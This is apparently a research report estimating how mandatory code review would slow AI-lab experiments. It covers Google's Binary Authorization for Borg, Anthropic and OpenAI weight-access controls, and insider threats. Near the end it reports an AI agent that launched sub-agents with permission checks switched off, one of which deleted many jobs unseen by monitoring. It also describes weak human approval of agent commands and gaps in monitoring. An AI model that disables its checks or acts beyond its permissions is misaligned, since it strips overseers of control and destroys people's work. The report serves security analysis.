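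The data come from one company, which was not randomly selected, had unlimited AI budgets, and was unusually keen to use the tools. Developers also chose when to start using them. These problems mainly affect the estimate of how much AI raised output, which He and colleagues put at about 1.5 times per developer after adjusting for company-wide trends. The review figures are simple counts, and the arithmetic behind them would apply anywhere the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers.

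A laboratory that strictly requires code review could not let a third of changes through unread, as the company did. It would have to find more reviewers or accept longer queues. Reviewers might instead rubber-stamp changes. This possibility deserves the most attention because the laboratory would still face the delay but get little of the protection.

### Costs that the logs leave out

These studies contain little evidence about reviewers' working time. Google's median reviewer handles four changes a week, and 80 per cent of reviewers handle fewer than ten. At the median rate, the researcher's 30 requests would be a week's reviewing for seven or eight people. That overstates the burden, because people could manage more than a typical load and many of her changes alter a single number. Still, reviewing at a researcher's pace would be a different job from the reviewing Google's engineers do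 between other tasks.

None of these studies quantified task switching, though Meta designed a tool to reduce it. Next Reviewable Diff offers a reviewer another change as soon as she finishes one, so she can review several in one sitting. After the launch, Meta reported 17 per cent more review actions per day. People who used the tool did 44 per cent more than the average reviewer, but keen reviewers may have been more likely to adopt it. Batching helps the reviewer concentrate but can make the author wait longer, because a change that arrives just after one sitting has to wait for the next. A researcher who wants an answer in ten minutes needs a reviewer who accepts interruptions all day.

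Every measure above starts with a submitted change, so none of them captures changes that were never attempted. When an engineer drops a minor idea because review would take too long, the company's figures improve slightly because the queue is one request shorter. To measure this loss, a company would have to vary review speed between teams and count how many ideas each team tried. The loss may be modest in product work, because customers and managers ask for many of the changes and somebody has to make them eventually. Researchers have more freedom to drop ideas, and small tests that probably won't work are the easiest to drop.

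### Machine-learning research

None of these studies measured a machine-learning research team. The company-wide figures from Google and Meta may include some research code, but they don't separate it from the rest.

For short experiments that build on one another, the software figures probably understate how much prior approval would slow research. Researchers would request review more often and have fewer suitable reviewers, especially if the rule required a reviewer with security training who also understood the experiment. Google achieved its four-hour median with purpose-built tools and long practice, in reviews done for ordinary engineering reasons. A laboratory that began searching for hidden sabotage would be unlikely to match it at first.

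Other factors could make review less disruptive to research. Many experimental edits are tiny, and small changes at Google get a first response in under an hour. A reviewer who checks only whether a script could leak or damage weights can ignore style, naming and ease of maintenance, which account for some of the discussion in a product review. A researcher with several independent experiments could also keep one running while another waited for review, just as product engineers work on one change while another is reviewed.

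The length of the experiment probably matters more than any of this. A four-hour review would more than quadruple the researcher's 75-minute cycle. The same review would lengthen a three-week training run by less than 1 per cent, and a full day's wait would lengthen it by about 5 per cent.

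## Calculating what approval delays do to an experimental programme

Simple arithmetic extends that comparison from one experiment to a whole laboratory. The calculation assumes one-hour runs, ten-minute reviews, an eight-hour working day, and 500 researchers who each launch six runs a day. These are round numbers, not measurements from any laboratory.

### Experiments per day

Let r be the run time, w the approval wait (from request to approval) and D the length of the day. A researcher who runs one experiment at a time and needs approval before each completes N experiments a day, where

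N = D / (r + w)

A researcher running one-hour experiments completes 8 in an eight-hour day if there is no wait for approval, 5.3 if each approval takes half an hour and 1.6 if each takes four hours.

The formula leaves out the time she needs to read a result and edit the script. Allowing 15 minutes for that lowers the 8 experiments to 6.4 and the 1.6 to 1.5. AI agents need much less time. In a four-day research campaign described in *Athanor* (2026), reasoning took up 3.6 per cent of the agents' time, and they spent most of the rest waiting for jobs.

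Approval can also add no delay. On the cluster studied in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), peak queue times exceeded several days even for jobs that needed a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI training). If a reviewer reads the script while the job is in that queue, the total delay is only the longer of the two waits. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) found that long runs often continue overnight. A ten-hour run finishes before morning whether it starts at 14:00 or 18:00, so a four-hour wait for approval in the afternoon would do no harm, provided the job starts automatically once approved.

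### Running experiments in parallel

A researcher with k independent experiments under way completes kD/(r + w) a day. To get back to 8 a day with a four-hour wait, she needs five under way at once. This is realistic if she has the hardware. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), one agent completed 2.26 trials an hour and ten agents completed 18.15, about eight times as many.

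Running experiments in parallel restores the number completed, but not the speed of learning when each experiment depends on the last. Six dependent one-hour experiments take 6(r + w), which is 30 hours with the four-hour wait and six hours without it, however many unrelated experiments run alongside.

How much this matters depends on the problem. In a simple version, the multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options with unknown average payoffs. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that a learner who sees results only at the end of each batch can match the best possible worst-case performance with on the order of log log T batches, where T is the number of trials. Constant factors aside, that is under five batches for a million trials. A researcher comparing 20 strengths of a penalty term is in roughly this position and could manage with a few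 rounds of approval. But even here some rounds have to come one after another. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) proves a lower limit on the number of batches for algorithms that find the answer without wasting trials. Much research also does not start with a list of options. The researcher whose penalty counted filler symbols could not have submitted the fix at nine, because she did not find the error until midday.

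Parallel work sometimes speeds up learning. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), four agents learning to make toast in four environments scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours, while a single agent with a larger budget scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. The four agents could use each other's findings through a shared workspace, and the comparison covered only one task. *ComputeWise* (2026) cites a study in which giving agents a tool for running jobs in parallel made their results worse.

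She could also submit her next script together with three likely follow-ups, so that two steps need only one wait and take 6 hours instead of 10. The reviewer would then read four scripts for two runs. Covering every branch of a six-step sequence this way would take 364 scripts.

### How many reviewers it takes

If 500 researchers each launch six runs a day, they make 3,000 review requests. At ten minutes each, those requests take 500 reviewer-hours a day, which would occupy 63 people reviewing for eight hours without a break. If the researchers reviewed each other's scripts, each would spend an hour a day reviewing and lose more time to interruptions.

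If only 5 per cent of runs need review, for example because most experiments run on clusters without protected weights, the load falls to 150 requests a day, which take 25 hours to review. Four full-time reviewers could handle that and would be busy 78 per cent of the time. If the reviewed runs were spread evenly across researchers, a four-hour wait for each would leave every researcher with 6.7 experiments a day. But the 150 requests could instead come from 25 people who work on the protected models and need approval for every run. Exempting their colleagues would help those 25 only by shortening the queue.

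Six runs a day may be too low an assumption where agents launch the jobs. At ten minutes a job, the 500 jobs in the *Athanor* campaign would have taken 83 hours to review. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days, about one every four minutes. Reviewing them would have taken 117 hours, more than twice as long as running them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put agent use in its research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Much of that work launches no jobs, but human review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic as the company produces more code, according to *When AI builds itself*.

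### How waits grow as reviewers get busier

Dividing hours by people gives the minimum staff, but a laboratory with only the minimum would have very long queues. For a single reviewer, the standard formula is

mean wait = service time × u / (1 − u)

where service time is the average length of a review and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula covers the wait before the review starts, so w also includes the ten minutes of reading.

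| Reviewer busy | Mean wait before review | Request to approval | One-hour runs in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 20 min | 6.0 |
| 80% | 40 min | 50 min | 4.4 |
| 90% | 90 min | 100 min | 3.0 |
| 95% | 190 min | 200 min | 1.8 |

A reviewer who goes from being busy 90 per cent of the time to 95 per cent does only a little more work, but requests wait more than twice as long. A reviewer with no slack cannot catch up after a burst of requests.

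The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version that multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. If every review takes exactly ten minutes, c is zero and the wait halves. If ten reviews in eleven take five minutes and the other takes an hour, the mean is still ten minutes, but the wait when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time rises from 40 minutes to 70.

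Steady arrivals are unrealistic. The 2021 study of GPU clusters found that submissions fell at night and dipped around lunch and dinner, so reviewers would be busier at some hours than the daily average implies. But a researcher waiting for approval usually isn't submitting anything else, so the queue grows more slowly than the formula predicts, although the experiments she would have run are still lost.

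Pooling reviewers shortens waits considerably, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. If ten reviewers share one queue and each is busy 80 per cent of the time, the mean wait falls from 40 minutes to about two. At 95 per cent it falls from 190 minutes to about 17. This assumes that any of them can review any script. If each can judge only one team's experiments, the laboratory has ten single-reviewer queues and waits are as long as before. Even with pooling, waits climb steeply near full load. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated two reviewers who took about an hour per 100 lines. The mean wait was 7 minutes when they were busy 37 per cent of the time, 2.7 hours at 81 per cent and 10.7 hours at 94 per cent, though part of that increase came from changes that took longer to review.

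Reviewers may also read less when a queue builds up, which the formula ignores. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who considers everyone waiting will rationally leave more low-risk work unchecked as the queue grows. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22 per cent, even though reviews took 3.5 times as long to come back. A short queue at a heavily loaded laboratory may therefore mean that reviewers are skimming.

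### Approving a template instead of each run

When runs differ only in their settings, a reviewer can approve a template consisting of a script and a list of parameters with a permitted range for each. The laboratory signs both the script and the list. At launch, admission control checks that the script matches the signed fingerprint and that every value is within its range, then starts the job without further human approval.

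The parameters should be numbers or choices from a short list, because a free-text field, file path or network address could turn an approved script into one that sends the weights elsewhere. The allowed ranges should exclude destructive values, such as training steps so large that they ruin the model. The template should also cap the number of launches, because outputs that are harmless one at a time can add up to a leak. Checking all this takes longer than reading one run's changes, but it saves time if the separate reviews it replaces would have taken longer in total.

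The closest evidence on how many runs would fit a template comes from *Themis* (2019), which examined 85 machine-learning projects on a large shared cluster. About 90 per cent of them explored different settings for a model, and the median project had 75 jobs. Reviewing 75 jobs separately at ten minutes each would take 12.5 hours, so even a one-hour review of a single template covering them all would cut review time by more than 90 per cent. But all 85 projects used a tool made for testing settings, so the share of ordinary research that would fit a template is probably much lower. AI agents can also work this way. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents wrote each experiment as a structured configuration file, and software expanded their proposals into about 25 variants per cycle.

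Templates do not help a researcher whose runs all contain new code, and on the day of six runs they would have eliminated only half the approvals.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose a laboratory has one reviewer, who is busy 90 per cent of the time with reviews that take ten minutes each. Suppose also that the laboratory tries one remedy at a time while experiments keep arriving at the same rate.

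| Remedy | Reviewer busy | Request to approval | One-hour runs in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100 min | 3.0 |
| Half as many runs need approval | 45% | 18 min | 6.1 if all of a researcher's runs still need it, 6.9 if half do |
| Same number of changes, each half the size | 55% | 14 min | 6.5 |
| Same code split into twice as many changes | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Falls as the queue grows |
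| Second reviewer shares the queue | 45% each | 13 min | 6.6 |
| Reviewer reserved for one researcher | 14% | 10 min | 6.9 |

The rows on smaller changes use Alenezi's assumption that review time grows with the size of a change to the power 0.7. Halving a change then cuts its review time by 38 per cent, but reviewing two halves separately takes 23 per cent longer than reviewing the whole. Smaller changes therefore save review time only if researchers leave out unnecessary edits.

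Researchers who get faster answers launch more runs, so adding a second reviewer would increase the flow of experiments. About 14 researchers, each completing three runs a day, would keep the original reviewer 90 per cent busy. With a second reviewer, they would launch more runs until the time to approval settled at about 29 minutes. Each would then complete about 5.4 runs a day, rather than the 6.6 calculated by assuming a constant flow.

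When a reviewer is near full load, any real cut in work helps, so the laboratory can choose the cheapest. When reviewers already have plenty of slack, hiring more barely helps, because most of w is the review itself. Exemptions and templates are then the only remedies that reduce w to zero, and they matter most when runs are short. Karpathy's four-minute experiments would take more than three times as long with a ten-minute review before each, even if the reviewer always started at once. Templates suit runs that vary only in their settings. Short runs that use new code each time on protected weights qualify for neither a template nor an exemption. Reserved reviewers are the best remedy for these runs, but they are expensive, because a reviewer reserved for one person would be idle six-sevenths of the time. For runs of several days, none of these remedies is likely to justify much spending.

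Laboratories can also shorten the review itself. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in a system running over a thousand agent sessions. Agents queued for exclusive access to GPUs that were only about 13 per cent busy, because each agent held its GPU while it built its program and started up. Building programs before taking a GPU, along with several other changes, raised the number of candidates evaluated per hour by a factor of 3.6 on the same GPUs. The equivalent for code review would be for software to highlight changes since the last approved version before a reviewer opens the code.

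### What a laboratory would have to measure

To use the model, a laboratory would need the number of launches per researcher, the distribution of run times, the share of launches that can reach protected weights, and the share that differ from an approved script only in their settings. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since it began tracking them in January 2025, but gave no absolute number.

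To model the queue, the laboratory would have to record how long hands-on review takes and how much that varies, separately from waiting time. It would also have to record the hours reviewers spend on other work and the times of day when requests arrive. It should track how long jobs wait for hardware too, since approval may overlap with that wait.

Dependence between experiments is harder to measure. Researchers could record on the launch form which earlier result, if any, prompted each run. The longest chains of linked runs would show how many successive steps each team takes in a week, and the laboratory could compare that number between teams with short and long approval waits.

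Hardware use is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing, so total allocation barely changed even though work on the restricted model slowed. Hardware can also stay busy when work is poorly scheduled. An agent in *ComputeWise* kept its simulated GPUs busy 93 per cent of the time and reached the right answer, but took 19 hours.

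## Google's enforcement of reviewed code on its Borg clusters

Google already enforces a reviewed-code rule on most of the software behind its products, using an admission check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). That software runs on Borg, Google's cluster manager, which each week starts more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with the files they need), according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

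The main source on BAB is Google's own account from May 2024. It explains the design in some detail but gives no figures on how much delay the rule causes or how many jobs are exempt.

### From trusted people to trusted code

When Google announced BAB in December 2019, it described a move from trusting a job's identity to trusting its code. Previously, giving a service access to user data meant trusting everyone who could start a job in that service's name, since any of them could choose what the job did. BAB ties the service's privileges to particular reviewed code. An engineer who may launch fine-tuning jobs but not download the weights could no longer get around that restriction by writing her own job, because she could only launch jobs with a script that a colleague had approved.

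Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, attribute the need for this enforcement to company growth. People in a development team know and trust each other, but the larger a company gets, the more likely it is that someone will tamper with code or data. Google originally created Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) to ensure that no single person could change production code without approval.

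### How a job gets its credentials

The process begins in a single repository that holds most of Google's source code. Each change needs two-person review and approval from the owners of the system it affects. Google checks that an imported package is appropriate, for instance that it is the latest version, but often doesn't review each change made by the outside developers as it does its own code. This gap would matter more at an AI laboratory, because research code depends heavily on outside packages.

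The build system that signs the provenance is a target because build instructions can contain arbitrary commands. A malicious command could steal the signing key or write false provenance, as Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues explain in *Deploying Code*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020). They recommend that a trusted process prepare the build and sign the result, while the engineers' commands run in a separate environment without access to the key.

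The program goes into a container, and an engineer submits it to Borg as a job with a list of settings. The job runs under a service identity, which determines what data the job can read and which other services it can call. Only the employees responsible for a service can start jobs under its identity.

Each identity has a policy, written by the service's owners, that specifies what code and configuration may run under it. Borg's central controller queries BAB to check whether a job meets this policy and, if it does, issues a certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services. Otherwise, the job won't start, even if the person who submitted it is authorized to start jobs under that identity.

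Google's account of BeyondProd, the wider security design that includes BAB, describes how a storage service handles a request for user data. The service verifies the caller's certificate and checks whether that identity has permission. It doesn't have to inspect the caller's code, because a valid certificate implies that the caller is on a trusted machine and has passed BAB. A weight store could work the same way, but it would also need a careful list of permitted identities, because passing BAB only means that a job met its own policy, which may be loose.

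The automatic check takes very little time when it works well. Spradlin and colleagues mention a target of 100 milliseconds. An early version missed that target by several orders of magnitude. It looked up provenance in a database by the program's fingerprint, but many builds produce identical files, so one fingerprint could match a huge number of records. The empty file alone had millions. An engineer whose job failed might learn only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance along with the program. Almost all of the delay a researcher would notice therefore comes from waiting for a human reviewer.

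### Three default requirements

By default, a policy has three requirements. The code must be auditable, meaning that the provenance traces the container back to human-readable source code. The code must be submitted, meaning that it was built from a specified location in the repository. The configuration, including flags and other settings, must also be submitted.

Google keeps a program's source code for at least 18 months, even if the author never submitted it. If an unreviewed program leaked data, investigators could read its code months later to see what it did, but auditability alone wouldn't have stopped the program from running.

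The submission requirement is slightly weaker than a review requirement, because Google says only that submission "generally implies" review. *Software Engineering at Google* (Henderson, 2017) described two ways unreviewed code could enter the repository. Owners could commit an urgent change before it was reviewed, and the author and reviewer then received automatic reminders until the review was complete. The repository also had an experimental section where Google did not enforce the usual review. Production code had to come from the main section, so a policy has to specify that section to be effective. Google may have changed these arrangements since 2017.

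The choice of policy would make a large difference to the researcher who launched six runs in a day.

| Policy for the job's identity | What BAB checks | Approvals for her six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Auditable code, submitted code and submitted configuration | Six, including the run that changed only the random seed |
| Auditability only | Provenance that leads to stored source code | None |
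| BAB turned off | Nothing | None |

Even the middle option would change how she works, because she would have to send each version through the build system. A notebook would leave a poor record, since BAB could trace the notebook software to its source but probably not the lines she typed into it while it was running.

### Blocking jobs and checking them later

BAB normally blocks a job that breaks its policy. It also checks jobs that have already started at least once a day, and notifies the service's owners of any violations. In rare cases, services can opt out of blocking with adequate justification, which leaves only the later check. An emergency flag also bypasses blocking.

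Spradlin and colleagues give several reasons to check a job again after it has started. The policy may have changed since then. The service that makes the decision may have been down, and companies often let jobs through when that happens so that a fault in the security system doesn't stop everything else. Owners also need to find out what a stricter policy would block before they adopt it.

A daily check is reasonable for a service that runs for months, but it protects weights poorly because a one-hour job could copy them and finish before the check. The notice would then go to the service's owners, who might include the thief. To prevent theft, a laboratory would need to block unreviewed code from running wherever a job can read the weights.

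### How strictness follows data access

Google requires BAB protection for any identity with access to user data or other sensitive information. Development and testing jobs without such access can run with fewer controls. Every Borg service must have a policy, but a service without sensitive data may have one that requires only auditability or turns BAB off. A service that handles sensitive data can get a looser policy only through an approved exception, which Google describes as rare.

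The policy is attached to the identity a program runs under, so the same program can be subject to different rules in different places. Google reasons that nobody can set sensible rules for software before knowing where it will run and what data it will reach. The researcher could try all six versions of her script on a small model under a development identity, then get one approval before running the final version on the laboratory's best model. This would save her five approvals if the small model's results carried over to the large one. If they didn't, she would have to continue experimenting under the strict policy.

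An insider might try to avoid review by loosening the policy, but at Google creating or changing a policy is itself a code change that needs review. The insider could instead try to give a loosely controlled identity access to the protected data. To prevent this, Spradlin and colleagues recommend treating access lists as configuration, so that changes to them also need review by a second person. They also suggest a "meta-policy", an automatic check that every policy meets a company-wide minimum. A laboratory could use one to reject any policy that allowed unreviewed code to run under an identity with access to model weights.

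### The exception for machine learning

Google's exception for iterative machine-learning development also covers high-frequency data analysis. Google doesn't describe the "alternative controls" it relies on in place of review.

The exception probably covers some work on sensitive data, because jobs without such data already qualify for looser policies and would have little need for an exception with compensating controls. Google does not confirm this or say whether the exception extends to the weights of its most capable models.

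Other Google documents describe controls that could fill the role, including isolation. In a document on its production services, last updated in June 2024, Google says BAB "might reduce velocity" in the early stages of new systems and in experiments with no sensitive data, so some jobs must always run without it. *Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) describes how Google sorts jobs into four classes. "Foundational" jobs, such as those that manage identities, run on dedicated machines. "Sensitive" jobs can cause widespread outages or read data such as customer records, and they run only on production machines. "Hardened" jobs are support work that uses BAB or runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the machine. They can run on production or development machines. All other jobs are "unhardened" and run only on development machines.

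This scheme would suit a researcher testing an idea on a small model. If her unreviewed script attacked other jobs on the same machine, the damage would stay within the development machines. The scheme would help much less with work on protected weights, because isolating a job from other jobs does not stop it from misusing data it is allowed to read. Google's example of an experiment that can run without BAB uses data that is already public. Sandboxes also make some workloads less efficient, with losses that can reach double-digit percentages.

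Google also denies most of its staff open-ended command-line access to production machines. They instead use "safe proxies", which run a fixed set of commands and require a second person's approval for the risky ones. Staff who need more can request temporary access, which usually lasts less than a day. When teams cannot predict which commands they will need, Google routes each command through a proxy run by a security team, which can require a colleague's approval. In research, a fixed set of commands would resemble RAND's certified interfaces. Approving commands individually would come close to the harsh rule of a second reader for every command, and would slow experiments at least as much as code review does.

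A third possibility is to record and restrict what a training job reads and writes. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google was starting to sign provenance for its models, which would link each model to the service account that trained it. An insider could then not change the weights undetected. Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe an "execution sandbox" that blocks a job from accessing anything except the inputs and outputs it declared in advance.

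The execution sandbox is the closest of these to a substitute for review, because it restricts code that nobody has read. But Chaudhuri and colleagues present it as an ideal, not as something Google had in general use, and they describe training as "difficult to sandbox". They also set confidentiality aside and deal mainly with tampering. A sandboxed job that legitimately reads weights could still hide a copy in its permitted outputs unless their size or content were limited.

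Google has not said which of these measures, if any, are the alternative controls, and Spradlin and colleagues describe no special controls for machine-learning work. The exception is good evidence that a company with long experience of mandatory review, and tools built for it, did not think prior review suited this kind of work. It is much weaker evidence that the alternative controls would protect model weights, because outsiders can't assess controls that Google hasn't described.

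### Why Google could adopt the rule

Google required code review long before it announced BAB. By January 2015 its repository held two billion lines of code and took in 40,000 commits per working day, according to Henderson, and at least one other engineer had to review every change to the main section. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) confirms that Google still uses the single repository and the review process. Even with good tools, review takes thousands of developer-years per year, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024).

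BAB therefore enforced a process that Google already had. Google says it could introduce BAB without many significant changes for its engineers. A laboratory where researchers run unreviewed scripts would have to introduce review and enforcement together, and Google's experience provides no estimate of the time and effort that would take.

It also helped that most teams used the same build and deployment systems, and that services already had their own identities, to which Google could attach policies. Lees and Chuvakin call it "a huge challenge" to enforce such rules across teams with different tools, and recommend putting one central team in charge of the route to production.

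Google also introduced the rule in stages. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a series of small improvements, many of which needed no effort from users. For example, the shared build service began signing its builds by default. At first, BAB only recorded what it would have blocked. This avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so new projects now usually begin enforcement after a brief trial.

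Before making Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) mandatory, Google asked for volunteers among service owners who would benefit immediately. It then set up a team to manage the change and found someone accountable in each product group, which Google says affected its success more than anything else. Legal compliance gave some teams a reason to cooperate, since financial reporting systems had to meet the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and BAB automated checks that staff had done by hand.

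### Which of these conditions an AI laboratory has

Google develops frontier models, so at least one AI developer has all of these conditions. Google also made the exception for machine learning, which suggests that the conditions are not enough to make prior review practical for experiments.

Other laboratories have less code and fewer services than Google, which should make it easier to bring the code that handles the weights into one repository. A laboratory can also require uniform containers on any cluster it controls. Service identities may take more work. If all research jobs on a cluster share one identity with broad access, the laboratory must first separate the jobs that need the weights from those that don't.

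The largest gap is probably the habit of reviewing code. Researchers who run short experiments would get little immediate benefit from volunteering. Teams that run models for customers would be better first volunteers, because their jobs need constant access to the weights and their code can wait for a reviewer.

The laboratory could meanwhile run the same policy on its research clusters without blocking any jobs, then count from the logs how many the rule would have stopped. Google's account does not include such a figure for research jobs.

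## What AI laboratories report about their own controls

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that a second person has to approve changes to certain infrastructure code and requests for access to model weights. Neither company has described a similar rule for every script a researcher runs. Both are reporting on their own security, so they have an interest in making it look strong. Depending on the occasion, they also have an interest in presenting it as either a small burden or a large sacrifice.

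### Anthropic's rules for code

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. The company added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the main ones.

Anthropic's code rules apply to repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, every commit must carry a cryptographic signature, and a designated team owns each critical part of the code. The signature ties a change to its author's key, which makes it harder for an attacker to commit code in someone else's name. Ownership usually means that someone from the owning team must approve a change, so an author cannot choose a friendly reviewer from another team instead. Anthropic does not specify which changes need the additional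 reviews or how many people must take part.

Anthropic says these measures do not significantly reduce "engineering velocity". It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because the rules cover a limited set of repositories, much of the code in them is probably long-lived, and Claude helps review routine changes. But the rules would hardly affect a researcher who edits an experimental script several times a day in another repository, so the claim is weak evidence about how much review would slow her work.

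Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that humans review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These codebases hold most of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only "some research code". Automated tests also check that new infrastructure code does not break security rules, for example by allowing traffic between two machines that should not be able to communicate.

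Under this arrangement, researchers need review to merge code but not to run it. A researcher who tries six versions of a penalty term and merges only the last would need one approval, after finishing the experiments. The rule resembles SLSA's treatment of experimental branches. It does not by itself stop unmerged code from running in the same environment as the model weights.

Two of Anthropic's other controls are less similar to Google's admission check than they sound. Anthropic uses binary allowlisting, which lets only approved software run, on employees' devices, not on cluster jobs. It also verifies signatures in its build pipeline, using the SLSA framework, but does not claim that its clusters refuse programs built from unreviewed code.

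Anthropic's page of changes to its safety policy still includes an older, more ambitious plan, a non-binding description of ASL-3 safeguards from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The plan included mandatory review of production code, so that nobody would need persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, and research tools that worked without direct access to the weights. The security team would review all infrastructure changes. Even this plan limited mandatory review to production code.

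Anthropic's commitments have since become less specific. Earlier versions of its policy listed required controls. The company came to regard these as "overly rigid" and rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still promises protection at least as rigorous as before, but it may change the methods, presumably including its review rules.

The February report also contains rare evidence about approval at the moment code runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks the user before running a command that is not on their list of allowed commands. Anthropic concedes that this check appears weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It attributes this to users becoming less careful because nearly all the commands are harmless. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

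These users approve work they requested themselves, and an independent colleague might be more careful. But a colleague who read thousands of experimental scripts would also find almost nothing malicious, and so would have the same reason to stop looking closely.

### Access to the weights

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. By February 2026 Anthropic also required privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour and allowed only approved company devices to connect to systems that contain weights.

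This takes a researcher much less time than getting her code approved would. If a permission lasted a day, she could get one approval in the morning and run all six experiments. Anthropic has not said how long permissions last or how quickly colleagues respond, so the delay is unknown. This also gives weaker protection, because nobody has to read her script.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes a similar separation between controls on code and controls on access for the company's research supercomputers. Several people had to approve infrastructure code before it was merged into the branch used for deployment. A separate service called AccessManager sent each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time.

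OpenAI's clusters also used admission control, but to limit a job's privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, software that isolates a program from the machine it runs on. OpenAI did not mention checking whether anyone had reviewed the job's code. A researcher could therefore run a script that nobody else had read, within limits on what the script could reach.

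OpenAI also allowed exceptions with "appropriate compensating controls", because research sometimes required rapid changes to the infrastructure. Like Google, it did not say what these controls were. OpenAI's account is more than two years old, and the company has since changed its research environments considerably.

### The insiders left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", the people who could do most with unreviewed research code. It also excludes state-sponsored groups that target the company specifically. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as any insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, which would include an ordinary researcher who fine-tunes Claude.

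Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion on 14 May, the same month it activated ASL-3.

Despite the exclusion, a fine-tuning researcher still needs a second person's approval for access, and Anthropic monitors its systems for malicious insiders. But the small loss of engineering velocity that Anthropic reported was for a standard that does not try to reliably stop her from stealing the weights. A standard that did would probably need much stricter control of her code, and Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is little guide to how much that would slow engineering.

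Critics have also asked how many people outside Anthropic fall under the exclusion. Executives and data-centre managers at its cloud partners might count as sophisticated insiders, which could put dozens or hundreds of people beyond the standard. An Anthropic employee replied that the standard does cover partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee added that Anthropic could still treat a theft as a security incident even if the standard did not cover the thief. This reply answers part of the objection, but the number of people with authorised access remains unknown.

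The exclusion matters more as the models improve. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that Anthropic still had only ASL-3 precautions in August 2026, when it held an unreleased model somewhat more capable than its best public one. Anthropic holds that no frontier developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. RAND reached a similar judgement about SL5 in 2024. Anthropic's position is a reasonable defence against comparison with its competitors, but in taking it Anthropic concedes thezvi's main point.

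### Whether the controls work as described

Anthropic's May 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some exceptions existed at launch. Anthropic did not say how many there were or what they were for. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a rule that requires two people to approve access has, for example, a dozen exemptions for research teams.

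Anthropic's August 2026 risk report listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The list includes two-party approval for access but not code review. Anthropic may count review as a different kind of safeguard, since its February report discussed review under monitoring.

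The August report also described a failure on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there, and outdated instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover the employee or the agents, so staff learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

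Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Its monitoring still does not cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters. By January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI systems search those records for threats.

The incident shows that an approval step can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because the instruction that switched off the checks was left over from an earlier setup. Under Google's system, such an instruction would count as configuration and would need review before a protected job could use it. The sensitive resources may not have been the weights, so the incident does not show that anyone could have taken them.

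Outside reviewers have checked only parts of the system. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which does not cover weight security. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These accounts describe no comparable outside test of Anthropic's code review.

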